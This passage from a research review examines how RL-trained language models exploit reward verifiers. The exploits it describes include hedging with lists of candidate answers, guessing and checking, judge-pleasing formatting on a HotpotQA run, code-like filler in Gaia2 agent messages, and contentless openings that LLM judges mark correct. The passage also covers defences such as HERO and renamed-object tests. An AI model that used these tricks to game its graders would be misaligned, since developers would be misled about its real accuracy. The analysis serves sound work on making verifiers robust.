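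A hybrid using Huang and colleagues' own fine-tuned verifier gained almost nothing on DeepScaleR and did worse than rules alone on the other two datasets, because the policy learned to exploit the verifier. In their run with xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout, and the policy scored 21.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4 for the best other hybrid and 15.3 for rules alone. They report no other benchmark for this run, so it shows that xVerify-3B can supply a usable reward but not that it produces a better policy than General-Verifier.

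### Second opinions on a sample of rejections

Cai and colleagues trained four policies, also with GRPO on DeepScaleR, to test TinyV, Xu and colleagues' small verifier for rejected answers. In one setting, a language model alone gave the reward. In another, rules gave the reward, but TinyV checked some of the responses they rejected and could reverse the decision. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

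| Policy | Before training | Rules | Rules with appeals | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 29.6 |

Training with the language model alone as verifier gave worse results than training with the rules for all four policies, and it left Llama-3.2-3B below its starting point. Adding appeals to the rules gave worse results than the rules alone for three of the four policies. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' results with hybrids, but the set-up differed in two important ways.

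The program selected only about a tenth of the rejected responses for a second check, so two responses with the same answer in the same form could receive different rewards if it selected only one of them. The paper again mentions no gold answer when it describes the verifier's inputs.

The appeal statistics for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggest that many of TinyV's corrections were wrong. The program appealed one in ten rejections, which came to 8.1% of all responses, so the rules rejected about 81%. TinyV overturned 22.9% of the appealed rejections. If it was always right to do so, about 19% of all responses were right answers that the rules rejected, nearly as many as they accepted, and the rules had a recall of only about 50%. That is possible if the policy often left its answer out of the required box, but it is far below the recall that other studies found for checkers on mathematics. It seems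 more likely that TinyV, without a gold answer, accepted many wrong responses.

TinyV reversed under 2% of all verdicts in that run, so its mistakes may not explain the whole drop from 31.6 to 30.1. Cai and colleagues did better than with the rules alone when they also used the appeals to correct the training update for the rules' estimated error rate. Their experiment is therefore a poor test of TinyV as a verifier that compares answers, but a fairly good warning against using a small judge without references to correct a precise checker.

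### Ranking responses within the rules' verdicts

A reward model has high recall and far too many false positives to replace the rules. Tao and colleagues found a way to use one without letting it overturn a verdict. Their method, HERO, gives each response a score in a narrow band around 0 if the rules reject it, and in a narrow band around 1 if they accept it. The reward model only decides where in the band the response falls:

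$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the rules reject,} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the rules accept.} \end{cases}$$

Here *s* runs from 0 for the response with the lowest reward-model score in its band to 1 for the one with the highest. With α and β at 0.05, rejected responses score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected response therefore cannot score higher than an accepted one to the same question, however high its reward-model score.

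When the rules accept some of the eight responses in a group and reject others, the narrow bands have little effect. They matter more when the rules reject all eight, because ordinary rewards would all be 0 and the policy would learn nothing, while HERO still ranks the responses. If one of them is a correct answer that the rules missed, the reward model may rank it near the top.

This effect can be large even though the band is narrow, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny when all the scores lie between −0.05 and 0.05. If eight rejected responses are evenly spaced across the band, the highest gets an advantage of about +1.5 and the lowest about −1.5. The reward model then determines the whole update for that question, nearly as strongly as a correct verdict would. If all eight answers are wrong, the policy moves towards the one that the reward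 model scores highest without access to the gold answer.

Tao and colleagues compared HERO with other rewards by training Qwen3-4B with each. They trained on either 2,000 problems whose answers rules could check or 2,000 on which the rules had rejected the model's answer. They averaged the scores on four tests with easily checked answers and on two with hard-to-check answers. GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check answers against the gold answers.

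| Reward | Easy training set: easy tests | Easy training set: hard-to-check tests | Other training set: easy tests | Other training set: hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| General-Verifier | 58.6 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as a verifier | 58.1 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

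HERO did best in every column. It also beat the rules and the reward model when Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model. On the easy tests, Qwen3-4B trained with rules alone on the second training set scored slightly below the 48.2 it had scored before reinforcement learning.

The second training set probably mixes problems whose answers are hard to check with problems that are hard to solve. Tao and colleagues selected problems by having a model answer them and keeping those where the checker rejected the answer, and many of those answers were presumably wrong. HERO's lead on this set may come partly from giving the model something to learn from when every response is wrong.

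Other experiments in the paper support this explanation. When the reward model ranked only the rejected responses and every accepted response received the same reward, the score rose from 59.4 to 61.4 on easy tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard-to-check questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from ranking the rejected responses. A weighted sum of the rules' verdict and the reward-model score did much worse than HERO, scoring 55.9 to 58.7 on easy tests depending on the weights. With such a sum, a high enough reward-model score can place a rejected response above an accepted one. A reward model ten times larger made little difference.

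HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward-model scores vary widely. The paper's equation multiplies the rewards by this weight, but Cai and colleagues point out that standardising rewards within a group cancels this rescaling. The weight can therefore have an effect only if the training program applies it after standardising or doesn't standardise at all. Tao and colleagues report that the weighting added 1.2 points on the easy tests and 3.8 on the hard-to-check questions.

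The reliability of the ranking depends on the reward model. For each question in a sample of training responses, Tao and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored a response that the rules accepted above one that they rejected. The median was 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, but on 13.7% of questions the ranking was close to random or worse. The measurement covers only questions with at least one accepted response, so it doesn't show how well the reward model ranks responses when the rules reject them all, which is where HERO relies on it most. When the reward model was the only source of reward in training on hard-to-check problems, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 eventually fell to almost zero.

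### Rewards without a verdict

Some methods avoid the comparison altogether by using the policy's own probability of producing the gold answer. The policy writes its reasoning as usual. The training program then replaces its final answer with the gold one and calculates how probable the policy considers it after that reasoning. If *z* is the reasoning, *x* the question and *y*\* the gold answer, the reward is

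$$r(z) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z).$$

Some methods use no verifier and instead reward a piece of reasoning with the probability that the policy gives the gold answer after it. If that probability is 30% after one piece of reasoning and 80% after another, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.8. Exact matching would give the same rewards on average, but each individual reward would be 0 or 1. Tao and colleagues describe VeriFree, one such method, as performing on par with methods that use a verifier. It needs no answer extraction or judge, so the policy has no verdict to manipulate. But the reward still depends on the wording of the gold answer. If the gold answer is 1/2 and the policy almost always writes 0.5, it gets almost no reward despite being right. Long gold answers also lead to low rewards, since even ten words with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35. If the gold answer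 is wrong, the method trains the policy to make that wrong answer more probable.

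## Hedged and multiple answers

A verifier that accurately judges whether two answers are equal can still reward a response that never settles on one. Suppose the gold answer is 12 and the response ends with "12 or 15". A grader that checks whether the response contains the gold answer will accept it, while one that checks whether the response commits to the gold answer will reject it. The first test gets weaker as the response lists more answers. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a response that listed all thousand would always pass.

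### When a list pays

Suppose a policy has three candidate answers to a question, which have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right. If it gives only the first, it earns an average reward of 0.4. If it lists all three, the list contains the right answer 90% of the time. Let *q* be the probability that the grader credits a list containing the gold answer. The list then earns 0.9*q* on average, which is more than 0.4 when *q* is above about 0.44.

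For example, at *q* = 0.7 the list's expected reward is 0.63. If the policy switches from single answers to lists, its training reward rises by more than half, while an oracle reward that gives lists no credit falls from 0.4 to zero. Training also stops rewarding the policy for identifying the best candidate, because the list gets the same reward in any order.

The threshold depends on how confident the policy is. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.95 and two others 0.02 each, listing all three raises the expected reward only when *q* is above 0.96. If it has ten equally likely candidates, listing all ten raises the expected reward whenever *q* is above 0.1, though a list that long is easier for the grader to detect. Lists therefore help mainly on hard questions, where GRPO also gives a single accepted response its largest advantage.

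An obvious remedy is to subtract something for bad responses, but it matters which responses lose points. Suppose every rejected response costs *c*, whether it is a list or a single wrong answer. Committing then earns 0.4 − 0.6*c* and listing earns 0.9*q* − (1 − 0.9*q*)*c*. The difference between them is

$$(1+c)(0.9q-0.4),$$

which is positive under exactly the same condition as before. A general penalty for rejected answers does nothing to discourage lists.

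A penalty for lists alone does work. Suppose the grader overlooks the problem with probability *q* and treats the list as an ordinary answer, and otherwise recognises it as a list and subtracts *c*. Listing then pays only if

$$q > \frac{0.4+c}{0.9+c}.$$

With no penalty the threshold is 0.44, as before. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to 0.64 and a penalty of 1 raises it to 0.74. The penalty also affects questions where no response is right. If four of eight responses are single wrong answers with a reward of 0 and the other four are lists with a reward of −1, GRPO gives the single answers an advantage of +1 and the lists −1. The policy then learns to give a single answer even when it has no good one, which may not be what the developer wants.

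Rewarding the policy for declining is a gentler approach. In the example, Yue and Vance's reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" would make declining better than committing to one answer, and listing several answers would be better than declining only if *q* were above 0.56.

Training can reinforce lists of answers only if the policy sometimes writes them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report that a policy first exploited the pattern whose frequency in its outputs before training, multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate, was highest. The patterns in that study were strings such as a lone bracket, not lists. A policy may exploit lists sooner because models already write them for questions that have several right answers.

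### Which answer the grader counts

The value of *q* depends on what the grader does when it finds more than one answer. The next table applies four possible rules to invented responses to a question whose only right answer is 12.

| End of the response | Contains the gold answer | First answer counts | Last answer counts | Must commit to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | accept | accept | accept | accept |
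| "15. No, I dropped a sign, so 12" | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| "12. No, I dropped a sign, so 15" | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| "12 or 15" | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| "15 or 12" | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| "12 if order matters, otherwise 6" | accept | accept | reject | depends on the question |

Counting the last answer handles corrections properly, unlike counting the first. Under either rule, a list with the best candidate in the position that counts earns 0.4, the same as a single answer, so a policy that already writes lists has no reason to stop. Only the rule in the last column makes a list score lower than a single answer, and it needs a grader that can tell a correction from a hedge.

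Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested such rules on generated responses to simple arithmetic questions. Some gave contradictory answers, some lacked a marked final answer, and some were close to the right number. Ray's loosest checker took the first number anywhere in the response, so it could accept one that mentioned the gold answer and then settled on another. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Ray then tightened the checker in steps:

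1. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the wrong responses accepted from 100 to 28.
2. Rejecting responses with inconsistent final answers left the number at 28.
3. Allowing only a very small numerical error reduced it to zero.

The second step probably made no difference because the first had already dealt with the contradictory responses in this set. It could still matter for a response with two marked answers. The percentages mean little, since Ray chose the mix of cases.

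Ray also ran 100 of these cases through Math-Verify, which accepted all 40 right responses and 10 of the 60 that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the gold number but had no marked final answer. A developer who wants to credit right answers in any layout would count some of them as right, while one who wants the policy to commit to one answer would not. A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted all 40 right responses and none of the other 60, though it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

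Some evaluations deliberately score a model by its best answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) reveal the clues to a question over several turns and score each conversation by the best of the model's answers. This is reasonable when each turn brings new information, but using the same rule in training would reward the policy for guessing early and often.

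### Questions with several right answers

Rejecting every response with several answers would be too strict, because some questions ask for several. The solutions of *x*² = 9 are 3 and −3, and a response may put each in its own box. Tao and colleagues give examples of such responses with the verdicts of four graders. The graders are the two versions of Math-Verify that they also used for their error rates, a simpler checker from the verl library, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

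| Gold answer | Response | Simple checker | Math-Verify in verl | Math-Verify, called directly | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs of numbers | The same pairs, each in its own box | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| 10 to 14 and −2 to 2, as ten integers | The same integers, in two boxes | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| Two lists of four numbers | The same lists in two boxes, in the opposite order | reject | accept | reject | accept |
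| A long set of triples | Only part of the set | reject | reject | reject | accept |

The simple checker rejected all four answers, including the three right ones. In Tao and colleagues' test on hard-to-check questions, it accepted only 10.1% of right answers. o3 accepted all four, including the incomplete one, and Tao and colleagues warn that such a judge may give too much credit. Only the version of Math-Verify in verl judged all four correctly.

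A grader that accepts incomplete sets of solutions rewards a policy for leaving out uncertain ones. Suppose a policy has established that three numbers are solutions and that a fourth has an even chance of being one. Under an exact comparison, its answer has a 50% chance of being right whether or not it includes the fourth number. If the grader accepts incomplete sets, leaving the number out always earns the reward. If the grader instead accepts sets with extra members, including the number always earns it. Accepting extra members is the same as accepting a list of candidates.

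A checker can avoid both by requiring the set of all boxed answers to match the set of gold answers, with none missing and none extra. This also rejects a response that hedges by boxing 12 and 15 separately when the gold answer is 12, so the same check works for questions with one answer or several. The main drawback is that it also rejects a response that boxes an intermediate result along with the right final answer.

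Tao and colleagues' examples don't include a response that boxes several candidates for a question with one right answer, which is the case that matters most for hedging. The examples also come from ordinary responses, not from a policy that had learned to score well with any of these graders. The zero error rate that Tao and colleagues report for the version in verl has the same limitation.

### Ranges and conditions

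A range works like a very long list of answers. If the gold answer is 6.46, "between 6 and 7" contains it, and a policy can always make the range wide enough. Rule-based checkers usually reject a range when the gold answer is a single number, because the two don't parse to the same kind of object. A language model judge may accept the range if it is told to check whether the response is *consistent* with the gold answer, since 6.46 lies between 6 and 7.

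Numerical tolerance can have a similar effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a grading prompt for science questions that accepts any number within 5% of the gold answer. A single guess therefore covers every gold answer in a range whose top is about 10% above its bottom. Three guesses with adjacent ranges would raise that to about 35%, and 70 would cover everything from 1 to 1,000. A loose tolerance lowers the number of candidates a list needs, if the grader credits lists at all.

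Answers with conditions are harder to judge. "12 if order matters, otherwise 6" is a good answer when the question doesn't specify whether order matters. If the question does specify it, the condition is only a way to give two answers. A grader can't tell these cases apart without the question, and it can't tell from a gold answer of 12 whether the question was ambiguous or its writer overlooked the second reading.

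### What grading prompts leave open

Many prompts give no rule for any of these cases. Tao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the gold answer and the student's answer, and told it not to solve the problem but only to check whether the two answers are equivalent. The prompt from Ren and colleagues has rules for rounding, algebraic form and notation, but none for several answers. It also leaves out the question, so the judge cannot check whether the question asked for one value or for all of them.

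Read strictly, both prompts reject lists, because "12 or 15" is not equivalent to 12. But a judge may treat a response as equivalent if it contains the right answer, and neither prompt specifies which reading to use. So *q* depends on the judge model, and possibly on how the list looks. A developer can measure *q* before training by adding one or two wrong candidates to known right answers and counting how many of the altered responses the judge still accepts.

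A rule added to the judge's prompt to accept any response that covers the gold answer would suit long descriptive answers, which may contain more detail than the reference, but it would also credit every list that includes the right candidate. A rule to compare only the final answer works well when a response corrects itself, but it doesn't specify how to grade "15 or 12". For a question with one right answer, the safest rule is to reject any response that offers several candidates without choosing one. For questions with several right answers, the same prompt also needs a rule that the response must include every gold answer and no others.

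A two-way verdict also hides how often the policy hedges. A judge could instead return one of four labels: right, wrong, hedged or no answer. The training program can then penalise hedged responses but not wrong ones, which changes the incentive to hedge. A rising share of hedged labels would also provide a warning that doesn't depend on the reward. The extra label helps only if the judge recognises hedges reliably, since a list of answers that it labels as right still earns the full reward.

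### Lists in place of a rule

Reward feedback can lead even a very simple program to favour this kind of response. Ray let two optimisers choose among fixed response templates. One kept and altered the templates that scored well, and the other adjusted the probability of each template. With the loose checker as the reward, the first optimiser reached an average reward of 0.97 on arithmetic questions, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of its responses. With the strict checker as the reward, its average reward was 0.76 and the strict checker accepted 76% of its responses. In 94 of 100 trials, random search found an accepted wrong response within two attempts. These results show that an optimiser will pick such a response if it is available, but Ray didn't train a language model, so they don't show that one will come up with such a response itself.

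There is little evidence from the training of language models. The clearest comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which used a task with a different kind of verifier. Models were given descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a logical rule that explains the difference. In a small example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

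The usual verifier for this task applies the rule to the trains in the question and checks that each gets the right direction. It doesn't compare the rule with a gold answer, because the same rule can be written in many ways. A response that only states "train 0 goes east" also passes, although it contains no rule. This is similar to accepting a response that contains the gold answer, since the verifier tests a consequence of the right answer instead of the answer itself.

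Helff and colleagues detect such responses by testing each one again on the same problem with new names. Train 0 becomes train t1, for example, while red stays red. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of train names no longer matches anything. They count a response as a shortcut if it passes the original test and fails the renamed one.

The next table shows results for the 250 hardest tasks. The last column adds the shortcuts to the properly solved tasks to estimate what the usual verifier would report.

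| Model | Properly solved | Shortcuts | Score from the usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, would rank first under the usual verifier even though it solved almost nothing. Shortcuts were rare on easy tasks and common on hard ones, as the incentive calculation predicts. They also became more common when GPT-5 mini ran at higher effort. Some models disguised their lists. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule for any train, but its condition was a long list of alternatives naming individual cars. A filter that rejects plain lists would miss this, but renaming the cars exposes it.

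Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, because they found none in models trained without it. The comparison is suggestive at best, partly because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in detail, so they had to presume which of its models were trained with RLVR. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts, although Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13 in 1,000 tasks.

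Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train problems for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the renamed test, keeping everything else the same. With the usual verifier, both scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the score on the renamed test levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renamed test as the reward, the two scores stayed together throughout.

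The weak verifier was therefore enough to produce the behaviour, and the stronger one prevented it. Both results come from one type of task and one fairly small model, apparently with a single run for each verifier. The stronger verifier's method doesn't transfer directly to most mathematics questions. Renaming the objects in a question doesn't change an answer like "12 or 15", so a grader with a gold answer has to check for hedging directly. A similar method could work when the answer is a formula, because a grader can test the formula on values that the question didn't mention.

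### Guessing and checking before committing

A policy can also try several answers in its working and report only the one that fits. Rules against listing answers don't catch this, because the response commits to one. Accepting the response isn't a false positive either, if only the final answer counts. But the behavior comes from the same incentive as listing answers, since a reward for matching the gold answer credits a lucky guess and gives nothing for giving up.

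Ren and colleagues studied such solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They count a right answer as hacked if the solution replaces the step that the problem was meant to test with a guess, a search or a remembered result. Trying candidates is acceptable if it is a normal method for the problem and rules out the alternatives. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its percentage of thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that this contains 81% thallium, and stopped. To rule out the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), it needed to calculate their percentages too, but it never did.

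Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack is debatable in other cases. One problem asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it as intended. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right.

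A panel of language models, which saw the solutions but not the gold answers, flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. Among answers that a grader had marked as right, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.7%.

These rates are rough. On 300 solutions that experts had labeled, the panel missed 39% of the hacked ones and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. That argument is weaker for models with low rates, where most solutions are clean and false alarms affect the estimate more. Still, their correction for an earlier version of the detector raised the estimates for the three strongest models it covered.

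The form of the answer also seems to matter. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark whose answers are mostly formulas. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas. This is only a correlation, but it fits the incentive, because guessing is more useful when the policy can easily test many candidates.

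They also tried to discourage guessing with instructions. Three models answered the hard problems with a standard prompt and with stricter ones that demanded a proper derivation and let the model say it could not solve the problem. With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and the models declined 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. A milder prompt, which permitted an exhaustive search where that was the natural method, reduced accuracy to 39.8% without reducing the properly derived share. An explicit way to decline therefore removed some lucky guesses with little loss of properly derived answers, though the experiment changed only the prompt, not the training.

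Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR teaches models to guess and check, but don't claim to have shown it. Their comparison of successive models gives the idea mixed support. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus series it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. If more RLVR simply produced more guessing, the share should mostly have risen, but newer models can also solve more of the problems properly and so have less need to guess. Separating the two effects would take a controlled experiment like the one with the trains, in which the same model is trained once with a reward for the final answer alone and once with a reward that also depends on the derivation.

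## Outputs that win credit through format or without an answer

Policies have earned rewards for wrong answers in a particular layout and for responses with no answer at all, as well as for lists of candidates that include the gold answer. In each case below, the judge had the gold answer in its prompt.

### Why a judge can skip the comparison

A rule-based checker can reach a verdict only by comparing the two answers. A language model writes whatever text is probable after its prompt, and the instruction to compare is only one part of that prompt.

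Suppose the question is 12 × 7, the gold answer is 84, and the response contains only a heading that announces a solution. A judge that follows its instructions looks for a final answer, finds none and rejects the response. Another judge may work out 12 × 7 itself and approve the response because its own answer matches the gold answer.

A verifier may also be more likely to judge a response correct if it looks like a careful solution, even when its answer differs from the gold one. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the response can influence that reasoning too.

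### A layout that GPT-4o accepted

"Format" here covers layout, notation and language, since some policies switch language to escape a checker. The best-documented case concerns layout. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, came across it while training models to decline unanswerable questions. Su used GRPO to train four models with four mixtures of rewards each, and one of the 16 runs went wrong. That run trained Qwen3-4B only on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o graded each response against the gold answer, using the long prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, and the response earned a reward only if GPT-4o labeled it correct.

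After about 400 uneventful training steps, the share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps, although the training data contained no SimpleQA questions. On HotpotQA, the share rose from about 30% to about 95%.

Su first checked whether the responses contained the gold answer or its main words. On 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but 6.7% contained the gold answer. About 85% of the accepted responses did not contain it. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of the responses, and 16.0% contained the gold answer. This test is rough because it counts a right answer in different words as wrong, but the other runs showed no such gap. The 31.3% is far below the 95% in the training curve, and Su doesn't explain the difference.

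Su then had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times. The acceptance rate varied by about one percentage point, and at least 95% of the responses got the same verdict every time, so random variation in the judge wasn't the cause.

On HotpotQA, 59% of this run's responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of invented "key context", compared with at most 13%. They were also longer and had more bullet points and bold text than those of the other runs.

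Su tested whether layout alone could change the verdict by asking GPT-4o, and later GPT-5, to add headings and bullets to responses without changing the answers. GPT-4o then graded the reformatted responses again. The table shows the share it accepted.

| Policy | Test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
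| | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained with mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Responses from the two ordinary policies gained 7 to 17 points. Responses from the policy that had found the exploit lost a few points in three of the four comparisons and gained 10 in the fourth. Su takes the losses as a sign that that policy's layout already suited the judge best, but the 10-point gain doesn't fit that explanation.

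The test may also have changed answers as well as layout, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 know many of the answers and could have corrected some while reformatting. That would explain why GPT-5 produced the larger gains. Su does not report how many reformatted responses contained the gold answer, which could have ruled this out. Even if all the gains came from layout, they raised the untrained model to at most 20% on SimpleQA, not 31%. The invented context probably contributed too, much as supporting explanations made judges more lenient in Cai and colleagues' experiment with images.

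Su then replaced the judge's prompt with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the predicted answer is equivalent to the gold answer. The new judge also always outputs its most probable verdict, whereas the old one sampled with some randomness. Su doesn't say whether the underlying model changed too. The exploit hasn't recurred in "many more" runs, but it had appeared in only one of the original 16. If each run had a 1-in-16 chance of showing the exploit, it would take about 46 clean runs before luck became an unlikely explanation for its absence.

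### Code-like text in an agent's message

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that arose while training agents, which are models that act through software tools. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in a simulated phone with email, a calendar, contacts and other apps. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a sequence of reference actions. It requires exact matches for items such as the identifier of an email. For free text, such as the content of a message, a language model is given the task, the agent's text and the reference text, and judges whether the two texts are equivalent.

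When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as a training reward, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. These tasks require only one such action, a message that gives the user the answer, so the verdict depends heavily on the language model. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complex code-like text. One task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most events. The judge accepted a message that announced the result but continued with a long series of template commands and never named anyone.

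Froger and colleagues say that such text overwhelmed the judge, though the judge may instead have given credit for code that seemed capable of producing the answer. A second check, in which the judge assesses the message's style in the same way for every task, stopped the exploit. The researchers saw no further exploits in follow-up experiments but give no figures.

We can learn little about this kind of failure from the verifier's accuracy on ordinary responses. On 450 human-labeled runs, the verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. The same language model, given all the actions and criteria in a single prompt, had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. Together with the reported agreement rates, these figures imply that the single-prompt version accepted about a third of the failed runs and the full verifier under 1%. Dividing the comparison into small checks therefore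 helped a great deal. But the 450 runs came from models attempting the benchmark, none of which had trained against the verifier.

### Rewards for no answer at all

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a policy that stopped answering questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B to compare its responses with reference answers. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They then tested the policy on 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases it wrote only a short heading introducing its thought process, and nearly all the other responses were a single sentence saying it would solve the problem. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

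To see how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues gave twelve judges ten responses without content. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings like those the policy had learned, some in other languages. They paired each with the questions and reference answers from five datasets, three of them in mathematics. No response contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive and nobody had to label the results. The prompt for the general-purpose judges told them to reject unclear or incomplete responses.

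The next table shows the average false positive rate, the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset, and each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
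| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the responses without content. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people on ordinary answers would have missed this weakness. For training, a judge's highest acceptance rate on any one of these responses matters more than its average, because a policy can exploit a single response that works. General-Verifier almost always rejected most of the ten responses, but on AIME problems it accepted one of them, an opening phrase, 87% of the time.

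Judges are vulnerable on different questions. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% of these responses on GSM8K, which contains primary-school arithmetic problems, and 3.6% on AIME problems. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. The newest of these judges dates from May 2025, so current models may do better.

Blocking known phrases wouldn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their English openings and tried six of them on GPT-4o, which accepted them 5% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the dataset.

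### Testing whether judges solve the question themselves

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own answer instead of with the response it was judging. They rarely saw other models do this openly, but they suspect it explains why large Qwen2.5 judges accepted more of these responses than medium-sized ones did. Their experiments with different prompts offer a way to test this explanation.

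In the main experiment, the general-purpose judges could output only "yes" or "no". In another, four of them reasoned step by step before each verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five. The table shows how many responses without content the judges accepted. The two AIME figures for Llama models with reasoning are averages calculated from the paper's results for each response.

| Judge | Prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
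|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | verdict only | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| | reasoning | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | verdict only | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| | reasoning | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | verdict only | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| | reasoning | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | verdict only | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| | reasoning | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |

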